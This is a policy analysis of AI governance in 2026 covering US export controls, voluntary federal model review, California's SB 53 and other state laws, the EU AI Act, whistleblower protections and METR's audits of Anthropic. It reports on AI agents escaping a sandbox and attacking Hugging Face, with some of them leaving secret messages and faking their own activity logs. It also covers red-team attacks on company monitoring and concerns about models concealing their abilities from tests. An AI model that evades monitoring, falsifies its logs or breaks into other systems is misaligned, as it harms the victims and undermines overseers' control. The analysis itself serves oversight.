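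The legal basis was new as well. The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. According to Mayer Brown, the department had also never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's legal powers.

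Just Security notes that some people saw the June letter as a continuation of an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The reported jailbreak would be an innocent reason for the government to single out Anthropic, but only the government could show whether it was the real one.

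On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

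This was close to what Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned about 17 days before the letter. Trump had signed the order by then, but the agencies had not yet designed the review, so there was no agreed procedure for a case like this.

In May, fear of foreign rivals was an argument against reviewing American models, because review might slow them down. By June it had become an argument for withdrawing two of them, because China and Russia might use them. In the worked example, Trump's fear in May falls under R, the cost of falling behind. The fear in Lutnick's letter falls under L, the loss from a dangerous model, and makes a government more likely to act.

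The episode probably increased the pressure on developers to take part in voluntary review. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. Officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave them early access to a cybersecurity model. These companies may have wanted to cooperate anyway, but they knew that the Commerce Department could stop a release.

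### A review framework that the public cannot read

Order 14409 gave the agencies until August 1 to design the review. On August 4 the White House went through a draft framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Nolan said the meeting was meant to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Because the framework stayed private, the meeting could clear this up only for the companies invited.

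*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process worked. They argued that Congress needed the same information because it was considering AI laws. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and lead to regulatory capture.

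The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. Publishing them could show foreign intelligence services what the agency looks for and let a developer tune a model to score just below the threshold. But these risks do little to justify hiding who makes a decision, how long it takes or how a company can challenge it.

### The accord, the task force and the auditors

The summer's break-ins made the companies' own controls a more pressing subject. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic confirmed that its own models had broken into other systems three times. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in which they accepted responsibility for the safety of their own technology. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

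*Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised. The executive order in the title is separate from the accord and was issued the same day. It required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The accord contained no dates, but the White House published deadlines in early December, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

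| Layer | What it does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring controls | Track a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that staff correct any problems | Form by December 31 |
| Outside auditor | Judges whether the safeguards work as intended | Hire by December 31 |
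| Independent board committee | Receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31 |

The accord covers more than Order 14409 does. Monitoring begins during training, when governments normally see almost nothing, and it extends to biological and chemical dangers. But under the four layers, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so directors will learn more about their models while officials may not learn anything. A company can also meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since there is no set date for finishing an audit.

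Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it some.

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. It answers to the president and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel.

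The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes its first decisions. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks, biological and dual-use risks, and control of models. Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to a White House account of the meeting, the group did not discuss new laws or rules.

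Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulatory body for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have such a body, FINRA, which writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a federal agency. An agency supervising the AI industry's body could correct weak standards if it understood the companies well, but otherwise it might have to accept whatever the industry proposed.

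### Rivalry, lobbying and security fears

Trump said he cancelled the May order because of rivalry with China. Sacks had just made the same argument by telephone, and some companies had commercial reasons for wanting a shorter review or none. The influence of rivalry is therefore hard to separate from that of lobbying. Trump's concern about China strengthened Sacks's argument, but Trump might have signed the order on May 21 if nobody had called.

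Neither explanation alone fits the events of June. If Trump had really believed that a voluntary review would endanger the American lead, shortening it to 30 days would only have reduced the danger. If the opponents of review had controlled the policy, Trump would not have signed nearly the same text twelve days later. Lobbying probably delayed the order and helped to shorten the review, but it did not stop the government from setting one up.

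Security fears better explain why policy moved towards oversight at all. The draft order followed Mythos Preview, the export controls followed the reported jailbreak, and the accord followed a summer of break-ins. Timing alone does not prove a cause, and domestic politics may have contributed. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested in May that Trump, whose poll numbers were falling, might come to see an advantage in siding with voters who distrust the AI industry. But the review under Order 14409 covers only the kind of danger that Mythos Preview had revealed, which suggests that a specific fear prompted it.

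Frazier and Rozenshtein called voluntary measures the "ceiling" of the administration's AI policy, and by early December that was still largely true. The export controls were binding, but they applied to one company for 18 days. The task force describes incident reporting as mandatory but has named no penalty. Fear of attack seems to have led the administration to learn more about frontier models, while rivalry and industry lobbying may have discouraged it from turning what it learned into general rules. This explanation fits most of the events, though a president's dislike of regulation would have had much the same effect.

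### What officials learned and Congress did not

By the autumn of 2026, federal officials could learn things about frontier models that they had no regular way of learning in 2025. Several companies had shown them models before release, and a classified test was supposed to identify the most dangerous models. Very little of this information reached anyone else.

Order 14409 directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to report to Congress or publish anything. Some members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they cannot use classified results to make a public case for a law. The public learned the details of the May draft from a leak, and learned of the export controls from Anthropic.

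Early access has therefore narrowed the information gap between AI companies and the executive branch, but not the gap between the executive branch and everyone else, including Congress. This matters for regulation because only Congress can pass a law that the next president cannot revoke alone. Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed Order 14409 but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". A future president could dismantle the current arrangements just as quickly, and Congress would then know little about what the executive branch had learned from them.

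The outside auditors may not help much with this, because none of the commitments the White House published in December requires a company to make its auditor's findings public.

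## Disclosure laws, incident reports and protection for insiders

Early access under Order 14409 depends on a company's consent, whereas a disclosure law applies without it. Such a law has to specify who must report, what they must report, to whom and by when, and what happens to a company that fails to report or reports falsely. A weakness in one of these provisions can make the others ineffective. For example, a short deadline achieves little if the law defines an incident so narrowly that few events qualify.

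In the economic models described earlier, such a law would prevent companies from staying silent and punish false statements that they could otherwise make without penalty. The punishment deters lying only if officials have some chance of catching a lie and the penalty is large compared with what the company gains by lying.

California enacted SB 53, the first American law of this kind, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims.

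### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the computing threshold.

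The revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties, but it also spares rich companies with little revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up worth about $32 billion whose website had roughly 320 words. A company like that could train a frontier model and owe California only the lighter duties until its revenue reached the threshold.

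A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the risk that models used internally get around oversight. California sets no standard for any of this. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers need only describe whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

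When a large developer offers a new model to outsiders, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. This duty doesn't cover models that only the company's staff use. For internal use, the company instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so it has nothing to summarise if it has made no assessment. It sends these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

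All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
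- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The first three kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, so only the fourth can cover a near miss.

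SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. A large developer that breaks the law, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum penalty per violation is less than one day's revenue for any large developer. The law sets no civil penalty for frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

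### The first year

The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On August 10, a Cal OES official, Jonathan Snow, told state lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The article reports that SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

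KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes part of the gap to an exclusion for safety evaluations. The statute's exclusion is narrower, covering only deception in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Some left secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to escape monitoring. If so, the question was whether their conduct showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the company that would have to file the report decides first.

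It is hard to tell what else the law has produced. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual report with anonymised totals is not due until January 2027. Until then, the public cannot tell a year without reportable incidents from a year in which companies failed to report them.

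California learned more by investigating. After the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry and subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A state can use a subpoena to get documents that no report would contain, but it has to know that something happened before it can send one. California knew about this attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made it public.

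OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI's proposal would define such an incident as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not an agent that sabotaged OpenAI's own systems or escaped onto the internet without breaking into anything.

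Governor Gavin Newsom went further on September 18, when he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations appeared two months later and are summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

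A week earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic design as a response to the evidence dilemma, because it produces evidence for later laws. But they want California to build more capacity to evaluate models and companies' claims, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also list choices the state must make soon, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

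The Hugging Face case supports the second point most directly, because a law meant to produce evidence did not require a report on the most informative incident of its first year.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. The act creates an AI safety office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred, as PolicyRisk explains. Because reasonable belief is enough, a company cannot delay the deadline simply by continuing to investigate. The office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and large developers pay fees to cover its costs, according to BillTrack50.

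Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two states. The Act adds stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a yearly outside audit. *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours. Some duties, including the audit, begin only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

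The EU's AI Act covers more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and has no revenue test. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, evaluate and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

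A code of practice from July 2025 details how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They also agree to submit a first report of an incident within a set deadline, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

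The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines, including for incorrect or misleading answers. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue can be fined up to $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

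| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Main thresholds | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
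| Protection for insiders | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the act | Yes, with stronger internal channels | General EU whistleblower law |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### A break-in during a test

Suppose that on March 1, 2028, when all four laws are fully in force, a developer discovers that an agent in an internal hacking test has reached the internet. The agent used stolen credentials to enter another company's server and copied confidential files. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $2 million.

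| Rule | Must the developer report? | Deadline if so |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | March 16 |
| New York | Probably not | March 4 |
| Illinois | Probably not | March 4 |
| EU, model already on the European market | Probably, under the code | March 6 |
| EU, model never released | Doubtful | March 6 |
| California with OpenAI's amendment | Yes | March 16, if the 15 days stay |

The three states probably would not require a report, because nobody died or was injured and $2 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. A report could be required if the agent had also falsified its logs to escape monitoring. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois apply only to events that meet the definition of a reportable incident.

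The EU code has a separate five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks that involve the model. But the AI Act focuses on models on the European market, so it is uncertain how far it applies to unreleased ones. OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by August 12 but did not report it to Australia until September 10. If the three time limits had applied, they would have required a report by August 15, 17 or 27. That report might still have gone to a government other than Australia's. SB 53 allows California to share incident reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the US federal government, but does not list foreign governments.

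All these deadlines start when the company discovers or suspects an incident, so they do not address poor monitoring. OpenAI has proposed a duty to monitor models in training, which would reduce this problem and may be the most useful of its suggestions. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents through an online portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. That could help when the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did, although Cal OES does not have to read these reports.

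### Two federal proposals

In September 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and the Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford introduced a transparency bill. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC already pursues businesses that deceive their customers, so it has more experience in proving that a statement was false than in judging whether a model is dangerous. Because its chairman also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, it could be easier to connect the bill's disclosures with that task force's early-warning system.

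A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the plan as a way to give the federal government more information about AI's role in that work. State laws mostly leave this out. SB 53 requires summaries of assessed catastrophic risks from internal use, but a company could comply without disclosing how much faster its research had become. Companies guard the figures that would show this, such as pretraining loss, so the plan would be practical only with confidential reporting.

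*Congress moves at tech pace* describes another bill in circulation, the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports within 72 hours, whereas an earlier bill allowed 15 days. It would also create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners. The register matters because a government cannot notice that a report is missing unless it knows who should have sent one.

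### What insiders can add

The company decides what goes into a report. Under SB 53, an incident report needs only the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. An employee may know much more, such as whether staff skipped a safety check, which tests the company decided not to run, and who ignored a warning.

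For the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine what its agents had done between June 26 and July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question. OpenAI's employees could answer it. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that they had worked there on the danger of models hacking through the surrounding infrastructure, and that this danger was one of their reasons for leaving.

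SB 53 protects some of these people. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director accused in it.

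In court, the employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This helps employees because an employer can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

The weak point is that the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training software and notices agents leaving each other notes probably does not qualify, and neither does a contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards that critics had sought. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower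 law, but that law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries people about frontier AI is legal.

New York's final act dropped all whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's law includes it, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also mentions confidential reporting channels. The EU's whistleblower directive is the broadest. It covers contractors and former employees, and in some circumstances protects people who go to the press.

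Insiders cannot replace regular company reports. They see only part of the company and may misjudge what they see. Because speaking up puts their careers at risk, officials will hear from them irregularly. Their main value may be as a check on those reports, since a company is less likely to file a misleading one if a dozen employees know the truth and can safely say so.

### Paperwork that nobody can use

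A common objection to disclosure laws is that they produce documents but change nothing. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. The law may encourage vagueness, because it penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, which makes firm commitments legally riskier than vague ones.

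Companies can also change their promises. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 would allow this if the company publishes the new framework within 30 days and justifies the change. Outsiders could then criticise the weaker commitments, but the state could not block them.

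The objection is fair for frameworks but weaker for incident reports, which describe actual events and leave less room for stock phrases. Newsom's proposed baseline standards would make it harder for companies to weaken their frameworks, but would also require officials to decide what good practice is. The state originally left that decision to companies because they knew more.

Officials may also be unable to understand what they receive. Cal OES mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. SB 53 requires it to review developers' incident reports but does not explicitly require it to review the summaries of internal risk. The law also gives it no express power to demand the test data behind either. Confidentiality prevents independent experts from helping to interpret documents they are not allowed to see.

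This can improve with money and recruitment. New York's fees give its office an income that grows with the industry. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Cal OES, but another of its writers has gone to Anthropic, and a state is unlikely to outbid an AI company often. Even a small staff could make use of incident reports if there were few of them and officials could ask follow-up questions. Reading hundreds of pages of safety frameworks closely enough to find what is missing would take many more people.

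### State laws and national competitiveness

Trump's December 2025 order treated state AI laws as a threat to American leadership. Days later, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act (National Law Review). Critics of state laws usually complain that companies would have to follow many different sets of rules while their Chinese competitors would not. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork.

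So far the three states' laws are quite similar. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the states have created "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer that writes one framework and reports every incident within 72 hours will satisfy most of the requirements the three laws share.

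The cost is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall seven times as fast as before, so the law did not stop progress. But SB 53 demands so little that it is weak evidence about the effects of stricter laws. Newsom's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement could slow a developer considerably, so the worry about China deserves a serious answer in that case.

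Some critics would prefer a federal law to no law. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who opposed the state's earlier safety bill, told Mission Local that regulation works better at the federal level. California can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, and New York's law lets its new office approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk. But California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A weak federal disclosure law that displaced the state laws could leave governments with less information than they get now.

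## Independent audits of AI developers

Disclosure laws rely on companies to describe their own safety work. An audit adds an outside check on whether those descriptions are accurate. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit, starting in 2028, and the accord with the White House merely commits companies to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026. The best evidence on how audits work therefore comes from voluntary ones, especially METR's reviews of Anthropic.

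An audit can catch mistakes even in a report that a company wrote in good faith. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the latest model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR would probably have rejected the claim based on Anthropic's report alone, and agreed only because other evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported it. A government that read only Anthropic's report would have reached the same conclusion without adequate evidence for it.

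### What auditors can learn at each level of access

What an audit can establish depends on what the company lets the auditor see.

| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Released models and published documents | That a model has an ability, if a test brings it out | Anything about unreleased models or how staff work |
| Unreleased models and safety systems | Dangerous abilities before release; weaknesses in monitoring | That an ability is absent; how the company behaves after the test |
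| Internal documents and data | Whether the public account matches the internal one | What nobody wrote down, or what the company held back |
| Staff interviews | Why a figure changed; what happens in daily work | Whether the staff are right |

Anyone can test a released model. METR regularly estimates the length of software tasks that Claude models can complete, and it used these estimates alongside Anthropic's own report in a March 2026 review (METR, 2026). Passing a test proves that a model can do something, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given poor instructions or the model may have held back.

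With deeper access, auditors can test a model before release and attack the company's safety systems. METR lists two such attacks among its 2026 projects. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Officials cannot watch a company's monitoring all year, but an auditor can test whether it stops a deliberate attack, which makes some hidden action measurable.

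Tests of a model reveal little about how well its developer will contain it. METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and in the following weeks the model was one of those behind the attack on Hugging Face.

Auditors can compare a company's internal documents with its public statements. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. But the company wrote the documents, and an auditor may not know about others it has not been given.

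Interviews help explain the numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes some of the answers METR heard at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI help had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for faster progress. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Faster individual work may not speed up the company as much, because ten quick experiments can still produce nothing useful, and a quick experiment may have to wait for a training run.

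Auditors who work inside a company can also find things they did not know to ask about. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

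### The October review of misalignment risk

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal from tests. Others are that the known misalignment would do little harm, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

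METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their review "relatively lightweight". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a copy of Anthropic's own model Mythos 5 also reviewed the report, with access to the company's internal Slack channels, documents and code. A model is not an independent judge of the risk it poses, but this wider access shows that Anthropic could have given METR much more information.

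The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

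Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. The missing examples were therefore cut from Anthropic's report, not from METR's review. METR disclosed that these examples made the monitoring look worse, but did not say what they were.

### The November assessment of research speed

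A risk that is low because models are not yet very capable will rise as they improve, so the speed of improvement matters. METR examined that speed in much more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews, read the private version of the August report, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so METR depended on the company's records.

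The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

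When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Most of the team concluded, partly from non-public evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

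Anthropic's public account had been more reassuring. In August the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

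The public statement may still have been literally true. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was some distance from a factor of two, when its own staff thought it might already have reached it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it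 had observed from current ones.

### What the redactions hide

A government that read only the public version of Anthropic's August report would have overrated the company's monitoring and missed how close the company believed it was to doubling its research speed. METR's reviews corrected both impressions, but the correction about research speed came almost four months after July 15, the date of the models it covered.

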